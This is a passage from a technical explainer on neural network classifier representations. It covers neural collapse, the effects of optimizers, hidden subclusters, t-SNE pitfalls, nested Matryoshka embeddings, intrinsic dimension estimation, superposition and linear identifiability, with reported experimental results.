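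On ImageNet, the classes remain far from being points. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that the spread within classes stays substantial and is larger for harder classes. Their ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 100% on the best class to 16% on the worst, although the training set was balanced. Doimo's measurements are consistent with this, since 17% of the nearest neighbours at the end of his ResNet152 belonged to a different class. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the collapse hypothesis for both deep networks and the inferior temporal cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects.

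These reports are easier to reconcile with the 2020 experiments if collapse is a matter of degree. The spread within classes can fall a lot during training without getting near zero, and researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed.

### Which optimizers produce it

An optimizer is the rule that turns the training signal into weight changes. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, tested whether collapse depends on this rule. They trained two small convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using every combination of six optimizers, three learning rates, six strengths of weight decay and six of momentum. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next. This gave 3,888 runs of 200 passes through the data, from which they excluded those where excessive weight decay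 prevented learning.

The six optimizers form three pairs. SGD uses the plain update, Adam rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent updates, and Signum uses only the sign of an update smoothed by momentum. These three have coupled weight decay, which adds the shrinking term to the update before any rescaling. Their partners SGDW, AdamW and SignumW have decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. AdamW is the usual choice for training transformers.

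Zhao and colleagues tracked the sum of the readout weights over all classes. Collapse must drive this sum to zero because it makes the readout weights proportional to the centred class means, which add up to zero. Under SGD, the errors of the different classes cancel on every example, as they did for photo A (+0.27 and −0.27). The loss therefore never changes the sum, and weight decay steadily shrinks it.

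Rescaling breaks this cancellation. Suppose a network with ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1. Its errors are +0.9 for the true class and −0.1 for each of the nine others, which add up to 0, but their signs add up to 1 − 9 = −8. An optimizer that uses only signs keeps pushing the sum of the class weights away from zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that decoupled weight decay stops this drift at a value other than zero. They also prove that coupled weight decay allows the sum to return to zero if the learning rate decreases suitably, because it can reverse the sign of an update once the weights have grown large. Both proofs cover only the sign-based rule and assume the representations are already fixed in the collapsed arrangement.

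The table gives the final measurements for a ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST. Smaller values mean stronger collapse. The spread within classes is He and Su's separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes.

| Optimizer | Sum of readout weights | Spread within classes | Departure from equal angles | Mismatch of readout and means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
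| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Although Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse, the classes still form clusters. The spread within classes fell by more than 95% from its starting value with all six optimizers. In the AdamW run whose readout best matched the class means, the spread was 0.01 and the departure from equal angles was 0.14, both at least as low as in the corresponding runs with SGD, SGDW and Adam. The mismatch between the readout and the class means was 0.49, against 0.10 to 0.17 in those other runs. The optimizer therefore affects how well the readout matches the clusters more than whether clusters form.

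The full arrangement does not seem necessary for accuracy either. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, varying the mix of Adam's and AdamW's weight decay while keeping the total constant. Collapse became stronger as Adam's share increased, but accuracy on held-out pictures barely changed. Choosing the class with the nearest mean matched the network's decisions whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whatever the other measurements were.

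This study used small networks and small images, although preliminary results with a vision transformer largely agreed. Zhao and colleagues also consider weight decay essential for collapse in training runs of practical length. Min and colleagues prove collapse without it, but only for very easy data and in the limit of infinite training.

### Clusters that the labels did not ask for

If only the labels determined the clusters, every picture in a class would end up at the same point, and the last layer would contain no other information about it. The free-variable model predicts this collapse, and Zhu and colleagues found that networks show collapse even when the labels are random. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested the prediction in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by giving a network labels that do not match the natural groups in the pictures.

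Researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. They measured the average squared distance between the representations of every two original classes. Early in training, the pictures formed ten clusters, one per original class. After the network had learned all its training labels, these merged into five, and the usual measurements confirmed neural collapse. Yet each of the five still contained two smaller clusters. Even after 1,000 passes through the data, dogs remained closer to other dogs than to the airplanes that shared their label.

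To measure how much of the original grouping had survived, Yang and colleagues divided each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels, then fitted a linear probe to the resulting ten groups. On new pictures, the probe identified the original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers did need to know that each merged class had two parts, and they used the true labels to match the ten groups to the ten class names.

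They also tried labels that were too fine, made by randomly splitting each class in two. The representations again formed ten clusters first, and at the end of training the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data from four well-separated groups, two for each label. After training, groups with the same label still have separate representations. In real networks, the effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some learning rates and weight decay strengths made it stronger.

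### When the subclasses resemble each other

Airplanes and dogs look so different that a network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without treating them separately. But most useful categories group things that look alike. CIFAR-100 has 20 official superclasses of five related classes each. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on these superclasses, some of the classes within a superclass separated and others did not. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. The classes separated much better when the researchers assigned them to the 20 superclasses at random.

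In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same contrast in larger photographs. They used BREEDS, a set of hierarchies that group ImageNet classes by visual similarity, and trained networks only on the superclass labels. One version had 13 superclasses of four ImageNet classes each. They divided the held-out pictures of each superclass into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the original classes, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

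With the natural hierarchy, the scores were low at every layer, though above chance. When Nguyen and Kornblith shuffled the ImageNet classes among the superclasses, the scores rose substantially in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, especially near the end of the network. The researchers suggest that a network learns to predict each label in the simplest way. It can rely on visible features that the members of a superclass share, but if they share none, it may be simplest to learn separate features for each subclass and combine them at the end.

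A cluster may also depend on the training run. Runs that differed only in their random starting point had nearly the same scores, but they often grouped the pictures differently. The clusters agreed well only in the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled hierarchy. So with natural categories, a single cluster in a single network is weak evidence that the pictures contain a distinct kind.

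Architecture also mattered. ViT-B, a vision transformer, recovered the subclasses less well than ResNet-50. Some of that gap may come from the optimizer, because Nguyen and Kornblith trained the transformer with AdamW and the convolutional networks with SGD.

Unlabelled clusters can reveal practical problems that the class labels don't show. Nguyen and Kornblith cite a network trained on chest X-rays, in which one large cluster within the class "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) consisted of patients with a chest drain. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so a classifier that merely detects them is useless for diagnosis.

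### Classes the network never saw

Clusters also form for kinds of images that were absent from training. Nguyen and Kornblith took ResNet-50 networks trained on all or part of ImageNet and ran four other image datasets through them without further training. They then clustered the networks' last representations and compared the clusters with the datasets' own labels.

| Collection | Classes | Overlap with ImageNet |
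|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 5 | daisies |
| Aerial photographs of land use | 21 | at most one class, buildings |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 25 breeds |
| Makes, models and years of car | 196 | only general types, such as sports car |

The clusters largely matched the labels in every collection except the cars. The result for the aerial photographs is the most striking, because the network was trained on ordinary photographs, almost none of which showed land from above. The features it had learned for its own classes also separated kinds of terrain it had no labels for.

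Fine labels contributed little to this clustering. Networks trained only on broad superclasses did almost as well as those trained on the individual classes, except on cat and dog breeds, many of which had their own fine labels. A network trained on ImageNet without any labels also produced good clusters. Clustering failed on cars because the difference between two model years of the same car would seldom have helped to tell ImageNet's classes apart, so training put little pressure on the networks to preserve it.

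### Concepts without a dimension of their own

A cluster can encode a concept that no single dimension measures. Suppose the averages for huskies and other dogs differ by one standard deviation on each of 100 dimensions, and the dimensions vary independently within each group. With equal numbers of both groups, any one dimension identifies a husky with only 69% accuracy, too low to make it a reliable husky detector. But like the independent weak cues described earlier, the 100 dimensions together tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Huskies are also closer to each other, typically 14.1 standard deviations apart, than to other dogs, which are typically 17.3 away.

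Neural collapse does not require class dimensions either. It fixes the lengths of the centred class means and the angles between them, and rotating all the means together changes neither. Min and colleagues' simple network is an exception because its class means are perpendicular and have no negative entries, so each unit can be active for at most one class. Their result does not extend to deep networks or to subclasses such as huskies, which would differ along directions within a class's cluster.

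### Why a two-dimensional map can mislead

People often look for clusters by plotting the latent space in two dimensions, most commonly with a method called t-SNE. It converts the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points on the plot so that each keeps roughly the same neighbours. The plot can hide real relationships and suggest false ones.

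Ten fully collapsed classes are all equally far apart, but a flat map can hold at most three points at equal distances from one another. Some classes must therefore look closer together than others on the map, and a reader could mistake this for a similarity that doesn't exist in the latent space.

The size of a gap can mislead too. For each point, t-SNE chooses what counts as "near" so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. If all the distances shrank to a thousandth, it would calculate the same probabilities and draw the same map. Two groups inside a nearly collapsed class can therefore look far apart, although the gap between them is tiny compared with the distance to the next class. Even a cloud without any groups can break into clumps, because t-SNE prioritises keeping each point close to its nearest neighbours over preserving the cloud's overall shape.

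Yang and colleagues used t-SNE to find the two halves of each merged class before fitting their probe, and to display them. The maps alone would have been weak evidence, but distances in the full latent space showed the same two groups, and the probe's 93% accuracy on new pictures confirmed that the groups corresponded to real classes. When a network's true subclasses are unknown, researchers can only check the distances in the full latent space and repeat the training to see whether the same pictures group together again.

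## How many dimensions a classifier has, and how many it needs

A flat map distorts a latent space because two dimensions are too few to hold it. The number needed depends on what we count. The width is the number of entries in h, which designers set before training. The readout may need only some of these dimensions to reach a given accuracy. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to describe how a set of points varies locally. The number of learned variables can exceed the width.

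These four numbers can differ, as in photographs of one dog turning on the spot. Suppose a latent space has three dimensions, and a photo of the dog turned by an angle t lands at (cos t, sin t, 0). The width is 3, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone determines the point. A linear readout needs two dimensions to distinguish "facing right", "facing left", "facing the camera" and "facing away", with the scores h₁, −h₁, h₂ and −h₂. One dimension is not enough, because h₁ is 0 both when the dog faces the camera and when it faces away. If the network passes the four scores through ReLU, it has four learned variables, each measuring how far the dog faces in one direction.

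### Accuracy with 8 to 2,048 dimensions

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, measured how much accuracy each added dimension brings on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained one ResNet-50 so that the first 8 entries of h can classify a picture by themselves, as can the first 16, the first 32 and so on up to all 2,048. The method takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Each of the nine sizes has its own linear readout, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

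total loss = Σ L(W⁽ᵐ⁾h⁽ᵐ⁾, y)

Here h⁽ᵐ⁾ contains the first m entries of h, W⁽ᵐ⁾ is the readout for that size, y is the true class and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first eight entries affect all nine losses and the last 1,024 affect only one, so training tends to put the most useful variables first.

For comparison, the researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 for each size. They also picked dimensions at random from an ordinary network and fitted a new readout to them.

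| Dimensions | Nested network | Separate networks | Random dimensions of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.6% | 65.3% | 4.6% |
| 16 | 73.5% | 72.9% | 11.3% |
| 32 | 75.0% | 74.6% | 27.2% |
| 64 | 75.8% | 75.3% | 49.5% |
| 128 | 76.3% | 75.3% | 65.7% |
| 256 | 76.5% | 75.7% | 72.4% |
| 512 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.9% |
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 76.1% |
| 2,048 | 76.8% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

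In the nested network, accuracy with 16 dimensions is within 3.3 percentage points of accuracy with all 2,048, and with 64 it is within one point. Kusupati and colleagues did not repeat the training runs because of the cost, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

An ordinary network spreads its information across many more dimensions than a network trained to use only a few. Any eight of its dimensions are nearly useless alone, but keeping a random half lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. Choosing directions more carefully helps little when only a few are kept. Keeping the 64 strongest directions of an ordinary readout gave 48.1% accuracy, and it took 512 to reach 76.8%. Neural collapse may be part of the reason, since 1,000 fully collapsed classes would use 999 directions equally, leaving none that could be dropped with little loss of accuracy. The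 number of dimensions a classifier needs therefore depends on its training. Tens are enough for a network trained to use them, while an ordinary network needs hundreds.

Only the last representation shrinks. The earlier layers of the nested network keep their full width, and eight numbers can classify so well only because those layers have already separated the classes.

Some pictures need fewer dimensions than others. Kusupati and colleagues built a cascade that starts with the 8-dimensional readout and accepts its answer if the highest probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it moves on to 16 dimensions, then 32, and so on. They set the thresholds on 10,000 pictures and tested the cascade on 40,000 others. It reached 76.3% accuracy with an average of about 37 dimensions, roughly matching a separately trained network with 512. Using more dimensions reduces accuracy on some pictures, and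 always picking the best size for each picture would raise overall accuracy by up to 4.6 points.

### More classes than dimensions

Eight dimensions are enough to identify most pictures from 1,000 classes because a class doesn't need its own dimension. Even two dimensions are enough to distinguish any number of classes. If the readout weights of K classes are arrows of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle, then a representation of length r that points along one arrow gives that class a score of r and its neighbours r·cos(360°/K), so that class always has the highest score.

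In two dimensions, the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival shrinks quickly as classes are added. With 10 classes, a representation of length r has a margin of 0.19r, so a length of 26 gives a margin of 5. With 1,000 classes, the margin is only 0.00002r, so the same margin would require a length of about 250,000. Turning the representation by just 0.18° would then change the answer. Extra dimensions let the class arrows spread out, so ordinary differences between pictures of the same class are less likely to change the answer.

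Kusupati and colleagues also applied their method to a vision transformer with 768 dimensions, trained on 18,291 categories, or about 24 per dimension. Language models are a more extreme case. A model that predicts the next word is a classifier whose classes are all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands or more. The three language models that Schulte and Rügamer (2026) examined in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* each have 4,096 dimensions.

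Too few dimensions also restrict which probabilities a network can give. Suppose a network with a one-dimensional latent space has to predict the last word of "a cup of", with scores of h for "tea", −h for "coffee" and a fixed b for "water". If tea and coffee are equally likely, h must be 0, and water is improbable only if b is very negative. But water can be the most likely word only if b is positive. No single value of b therefore works for both a café, where tea and coffee are equally likely and water is improbable, and a desert, where water is the most likely word. A second dimension would remove the conflict.

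A classifier with d dimensions and K classes can set at most d of the K − 1 differences between class scores freely. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, those 4,096 differences determine the other 95,903. The network can still predict well if the combinations of probabilities that occur in real text are close to those it can produce. It cannot show complete neural collapse, because the symmetrical arrangement of K classes needs K − 1 dimensions.

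### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are evenly spread, the number within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵐ, where m is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions. In a high-dimensional set, nearly all the points within a distance r are therefore almost r away, and a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it.

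The standard estimator turns this into a formula. Write T₁ for the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, T₂ for the next, and so on up to T_k. The estimate at that point is

m̂ = 1 / [(1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(T_k/T_j)]

where the sum runs over the neighbours closer than the k-th. With k = 2 this is 1/ln(T₂/T₁). If the second neighbour is 65% further away than the first, the estimate is 2. If it is only 5% further away, the estimate is 20.5. A single point gives a very noisy value, so researchers average the logarithms over many points before taking the inverse.

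Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to the pixels of standard image collections. Each ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, but the estimates of the pictures' intrinsic dimension ranged from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours the estimator used. For handwritten digits, the range was 7 to 13.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a generative model that produces a picture from a list of 128 numbers. They fixed all but 10 of these numbers and generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, so the true dimension could be at most 10. The estimates settled at around 10. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish generated basenjis from beagles. It needed more examples to reach the same error when more numbers were free to vary, but increasing the number of pixels made almost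 no difference.

Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated that the 512-dimensional representations of a ResNet-34 had an intrinsic dimension of 19 on 100 ImageNet classes. They linked each picture to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along these links. Their estimate was the dimension of the sphere whose distances had the most similar distribution. It varied from 16 to 23 with the number of neighbours.

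If 19 variables describe the representation, it should be possible to rewrite each picture as 19 numbers. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to do this while preserving the distances between pictures. Assigning each picture to the class of its nearest neighbours was 77.0% accurate in 19 dimensions, compared with 83.4% in the original 512. The accuracy of a linear readout fell further, from 80.0% to 68.0%. The second network was trained without class labels, so this is not a fair test of how accurate a classifier could be with 19 dimensions. The larger loss for the linear readout fits the example of the turning dog, where one variable described every photo but flat boundaries needed two dimensions.

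### What the estimates measure

Early evidence suggested that these figures were fragile. Pope and colleagues reported that the graph-distance method behind the figure of 19 gave unreasonable results on some pictures. Their own estimates for ImageNet were only 15 to 22 when they used pairs of classes and shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels.

Schulte and Rügamer raised a more basic objection by proving that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in any network whose layers are Lipschitz, meaning that each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Convolutions, ReLU, pooling, skip connections and the usual normalisation steps are all Lipschitz.

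Suppose the share of examples within a small distance r of some picture is rᵐ, and the next layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3. All those examples lie within 3r of the picture's new position, so the share within 3r is at least rᵐ. If the new dimension were m + 1, this share would be proportional to rᵐ⁺¹, which is smaller than rᵐ for small enough r. So the dimension can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise.

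Yet in almost every study that applies the estimators to successive layers, the estimates rise in the early layers and fall later. The true dimension cannot rise, so the estimates cannot be tracking it. A constant bias would not explain the pattern, because the estimates would still move in the same direction as the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer saw the same rise when they estimated the dimension of single classes in ResNet-34. They also showed with artificial data that the estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows.

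Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension estimates reflect how evenly the variation spreads over the directions of the latent space. In the early layers of their language models, all the representations moved apart. The distance to the nearest neighbour grew by about as much as the distance to the 64th, so the ratios in the formula moved towards 1 and the estimate rose. A separate measure of how evenly the variance spreads followed nearly the same curve as the estimate, in both language models and image networks. This is a correlation, and they leave the exact connection for later work.

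The true intrinsic dimension would not always be more useful than an estimate. A language model's possible inputs are separate sequences of tokens with nothing in between, so the intrinsic dimension of its representations is exactly 0. Intrinsic dimension is defined in the limit as distances shrink to zero, but a training set only shows how examples differ at larger distances. The check with generated dog pictures suggests that the estimator can count a small number of smooth variations in pictures. It does not show that 19 or 43 is a reliable count of the variables inside a classifier, let alone the number of dimensions a readout needs.

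### How 512 dimensions can hold more than 512 variables

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, so a network that gave each learned variable its own perpendicular direction could represent at most 512 variables. Vastly more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular.

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 512 this is 0.044, so a typical pair is within a few degrees of perpendicular. Among 100,000 random directions, which form about five billion pairs, we would expect fewer than one pair to have a cosine above 0.3 or below −0.3. Using nearly perpendicular directions to store more variables than there are dimensions is called superposition.

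Variables stored in superposition interfere with each other. Suppose each variable is either 0 or 1, and the network reads one by measuring h along its direction and checking whether the result is above 0.5. Every other variable with a value of 1 adds an error equal to the cosine between its direction and the one being measured. If 10 others are active, these errors have a standard deviation of √(10/512) = 0.14, and the network misreads the variable about 0.02% of the time. With 100 others active, the standard deviation is 0.44 and the error rate is 13%. Superposition therefore works best for sparse variables, which are usually 0. Many visual properties are sparse, since most pictures contain no beak, wheel or zebra stripes.

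### The toy model of superposition

Space for extra variables does not mean that training will use it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of variables, most of them 0 and the rest between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

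h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one variable, and Wᵀ reads each variable back along the same direction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on variables the researchers mark as important.

When five variables were always active and the latent space had two dimensions, the network stored the two most important variables in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. As the variables became sparser, it stored four of them in two opposite pairs, and eventually all five as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition also increased with sparsity in larger runs, with 20 variables in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20.

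An example with two variables and one dimension shows why. If x₁ has the direction +1 and x₂ has the direction −1, the model stores h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuilds the variables as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Rebuilt x₁ | Rebuilt x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The network makes a mistake only when both variables are active. Without ReLU, it would also rebuild x₂ as −0.8 in the first row, so the sharing depends on this nonlinear function.

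Suppose each variable is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average squared error of the shared dimension is p²/3. Storing x₁ perfectly and always guessing the average for x₂ gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without, about nine times higher. At p = 1, it is 0.333 with sharing and 0.083 without, so a network does better to drop one variable when both are always active.

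*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important variables and describes three outcomes. The network may represent no more variables than it has dimensions, in which case their directions can be perpendicular. It may represent more variables than dimensions but still leave some out, or it may represent all the variables. Both the data and the width affect which outcome occurs.

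### When the stored variables are related

The toy model's variables usually occur independently, so interference is mostly noise that ReLU has to remove. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed that a network arranges properties differently when they occur together, as real ones do. They replaced the artificial variables with 10,000 common words, each coded as 1 if it appeared in a passage from Wikipedia and 0 if it didn't, and trained the same kind of network to compress each list into 200 to 1,000 dimensions.

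Some of the interference was useful. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions are similar, seeing one helps the network rebuild the other. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The twelve months lay in a circle because neighbouring months often appear in the same passages. Researchers have found the same circle in full-sized language models. The toy model with independent features would predict that training spreads such directions apart.

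The clusters weakened when the network had 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. Storing each of 10,000 words separately and filtering out the interference takes a direction of length about 1 per word, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If the network keeps only the 200 co-occurrence patterns that explain most of the variation, they add up to 200. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it pushes the network toward the second solution, which loses whatever those patterns leave out.

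A list of separate directions can miss relationships between features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a network that stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three might form a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. A list of five separate directions would not show which of these features belong to the same game.

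These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but not how many variables a photo classifier has learned. Prieto and colleagues knew the 10,000 words in advance, whereas nobody has a complete list of the variables in ResNet-50. The count would also depend on how accurately we must be able to recover a variable before we consider it stored. Researchers can estimate the count with sparse autoencoders, which search a representation for directions that represent variables.

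### Why designers use hundreds of dimensions

A wide latent space adds very little computation to a classifier. With 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes, the readout performs about 2 million multiplications per picture, while the whole ResNet-50 performs about 4 billion operations, according to Kusupati and colleagues. Reducing the width to 64 would save about 0.05% of the computation, so designers can use hundreds of dimensions even if most of them add little accuracy.

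Wide networks may also be easier to train. Gong and colleagues trained face-recognition networks from scratch with latent spaces of different widths, and performance fell significantly as the width decreased. Earlier face researchers had suggested that a narrow last layer restricts the information reaching the readout and makes the weights harder to optimise. Compressing the 512-dimensional representation of an already trained network worked much better than training a narrow network from scratch, especially in stages. In one test, the original representation recognised 97% of matching pairs of faces. A 10-dimensional version recognised 92% when compressed in stages and 80% when compressed in one step.

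This reason is weaker for ordinary objects, judging by the ImageNet results. A separately trained ResNet-50 with 64 dimensions was only 1.6 points less accurate than one with 2,048. The nested network did slightly better than the separate ones at every size up to 1,024, which suggests that training with spare dimensions helps a little, though the gaps are small and could be partly due to chance. The face networks had a harder task, with 10,575 people to tell apart and an average of 47 pictures of each.

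Having too few dimensions lowers accuracy most on fine distinctions. When Kusupati and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes into 31 broad superclasses, using fewer dimensions lowered accuracy on the superclasses much less than on the individual classes. With eight dimensions, the network might recognise that a boa is a snake but pick the wrong kind of snake. Going from 8 to 16 dimensions improved accuracy on types of garment by up to 11%, whereas eight were already enough to separate many songbirds. The linear networks studied by Saxe and colleagues similarly keep the broadest distinctions when they have too few hidden units.

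The extra dimensions are most useful when people reuse the representation for other tasks. In *WeMM-Embedding*, Zhou, Mei and colleagues (2026) used the nested method to train a model that places text, pictures and videos in a shared latent space of 2,048 dimensions, then tested it with only the first 64 to 1,024. Performance fell least on classification, more on question answering, and most on retrieval, which means finding the matching item in a large collection. The differences were largest at 64 and 128 dimensions. With 256, the model kept 98.7% of its full performance on pictures and videos but lost more on scanned pages and other visual documents, perhaps because they contain so much text.

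Retrieval is more demanding because it has to rank individual items, including many from the same class. The number of classes also matters. Kusupati and colleagues built an image search that used a few dimensions to choose 200 candidates and all 2,048 to rank them. Sixteen dimensions were enough for the first step with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a collection with 4,202 other classes needed 64. In another test, which added new classes with few examples, small and large representations did almost equally well on the classes the network had already been trained on. The researchers suspect that the additional dimensions matter mainly for classes with few examples, where the readout must rely on distinctions the network learned for other purposes.

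## Why the individual dimensions have no names

The class scores do not determine the axes of the latent space. Take any invertible matrix A, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Then

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

so a network that outputs Ah instead of h, with readout weights WA⁻¹ instead of W, gives every picture exactly the same scores.

In the toy network, for example, g₁ = h₁ + h₂ and g₂ = h₁ − h₂ can replace the first two dimensions. The readout then needs new weights:

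dog score = 1.0g₂ + 0.5h₃

cat score = 0.25g₁ − 0.75g₂ + 1.0h₃ + 0.5

Photo A, at h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), has g₁ = 2.5 and g₂ = 1.5, and its scores are still 2.0 and 1.0. If h₁ measured muzzle length and h₂ measured ear angle, the second network would classify just as well without a dimension for either.

### Rotating colour and roundness

Even two hand-picked features lose their names when the axes turn. Write c for an object's colour and r for its roundness, both in standard deviations from the average, so that a negative c means redder and a positive c means greener. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

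u = (c + r)/√2 and v = (r − c)/√2

| Object | c | r | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round red ball | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Lumpy green apple | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Round green melon | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Lumpy red apple | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The ball and the green apple have the same value of u, although they differ in both colour and roundness. The melon and the red apple also differ in both, but have the same value of v. There is no ordinary word for what either pair has in common.

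The rotation loses no information, because c and r can be recovered from u and v as c = (u − v)/√2 and r = (u + v)/√2. It preserves all distances, so clusters remain clusters. Flat boundaries also stay flat. For example, the line 2c + r = 1 becomes 2.12u − 0.71v = 1.

A person could still describe v as "red and round", since it mixes only two variables. Describing a dimension that mixed 200 variables would require a list of 200 weights, and nobody could predict its value from a short description.

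### What can favour particular axes

Some parts of a network treat its axes differently from other directions. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and never outputs a negative number. If a photo lies at (1, 0), a 45-degree clockwise rotation would move it to (0.71, −0.71), which a ReLU layer cannot output. Reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers keeps every value non-negative. ReLU therefore rules out many rotations, but an axis can still mix features with positive weights, such as muzzle length plus ear angle.

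Weight decay limits how far training can stretch the axes, because it penalises the squares of the weights. Rotating the axes doesn't change the penalty. A class with readout weights (1, −1) has weights (0, −1.41) after a 45-degree rotation, and the squares add up to 2 in both cases.

The optimizer can also favour particular axes. Suppose the training signal for two weights is (3, 1). SGD moves the weights in that direction whatever axes we use to describe it. An optimizer that uses only the signs of the signal moves them along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same signal is (2.83, −1.41), with signs (1, −1). Following those signs would move the original weights along (1, 0) instead. Adam's rescaling depends on the axes too. This can make training settle on particular axes, but that is no reason to expect people to have names for them.

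### Recovering the true variables up to a linear mixing

Suppose a few true variables, such as an object's size and position, determine every picture. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that under certain conditions a classifier's latent space must contain all of them, mixed only by an invertible linear map. This property is linear identifiability. Write z for the list of d true variables. The proof assumes that:

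- Each class c has a centre v_c on a sphere, and z scatters evenly around it on the sphere, with a probability proportional to e^(κv_c·z). A larger κ means a tighter class.
- The classes are equally common, and their centres point in enough different directions to span the space, which takes at least d + 1 classes.
- Two different values of z never produce the same picture, and the picture changes continuously with z.
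- The network has d latent dimensions and reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on unlimited data.

At the lowest loss, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probabilities of classes a and b is κ(v_a − v_b)·z. In the network, this logarithm is the difference between two scores. Leaving out a scale factor, we get

(w_a − w_b)·h = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

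for every pair of classes. Both sides are weighted sums, one of the latent dimensions and the other of the true variables.

With two true variables, s and t, and three classes, these equations might be h₁ + h₂ = 2s and h₁ − h₂ = 2t. The only solution is h₁ = s + t and h₂ = s − t. Both dimensions mix s and t, but the network has not bent or folded the space of true variables. With different readout weights, the solution could equally have been h₁ = s and h₂ = t.

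The labels need not describe the true variables. Reizinger and colleagues first proved their result for a task in which each training example is its own class, then treated ordinary labels as a special case. So if a network is trained only to name shapes, position could still become readable from it, as long as the classes differ in how position is distributed.

### Tests of the theorem

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They used a fixed neural network to mix known variables into inputs, then trained a classifier on those inputs and their class labels. They then fitted a weighted sum of the classifier's latent dimensions to each known variable. The score, R², is the share of the variables' variation that these sums explain on new examples.

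| Change from the basic set-up | R² |
|---|---|
| None (5 variables, 100 classes, κ = 10) | 99.8% |
| 10 variables | 97.2% |
| 20 variables | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| Tighter classes (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
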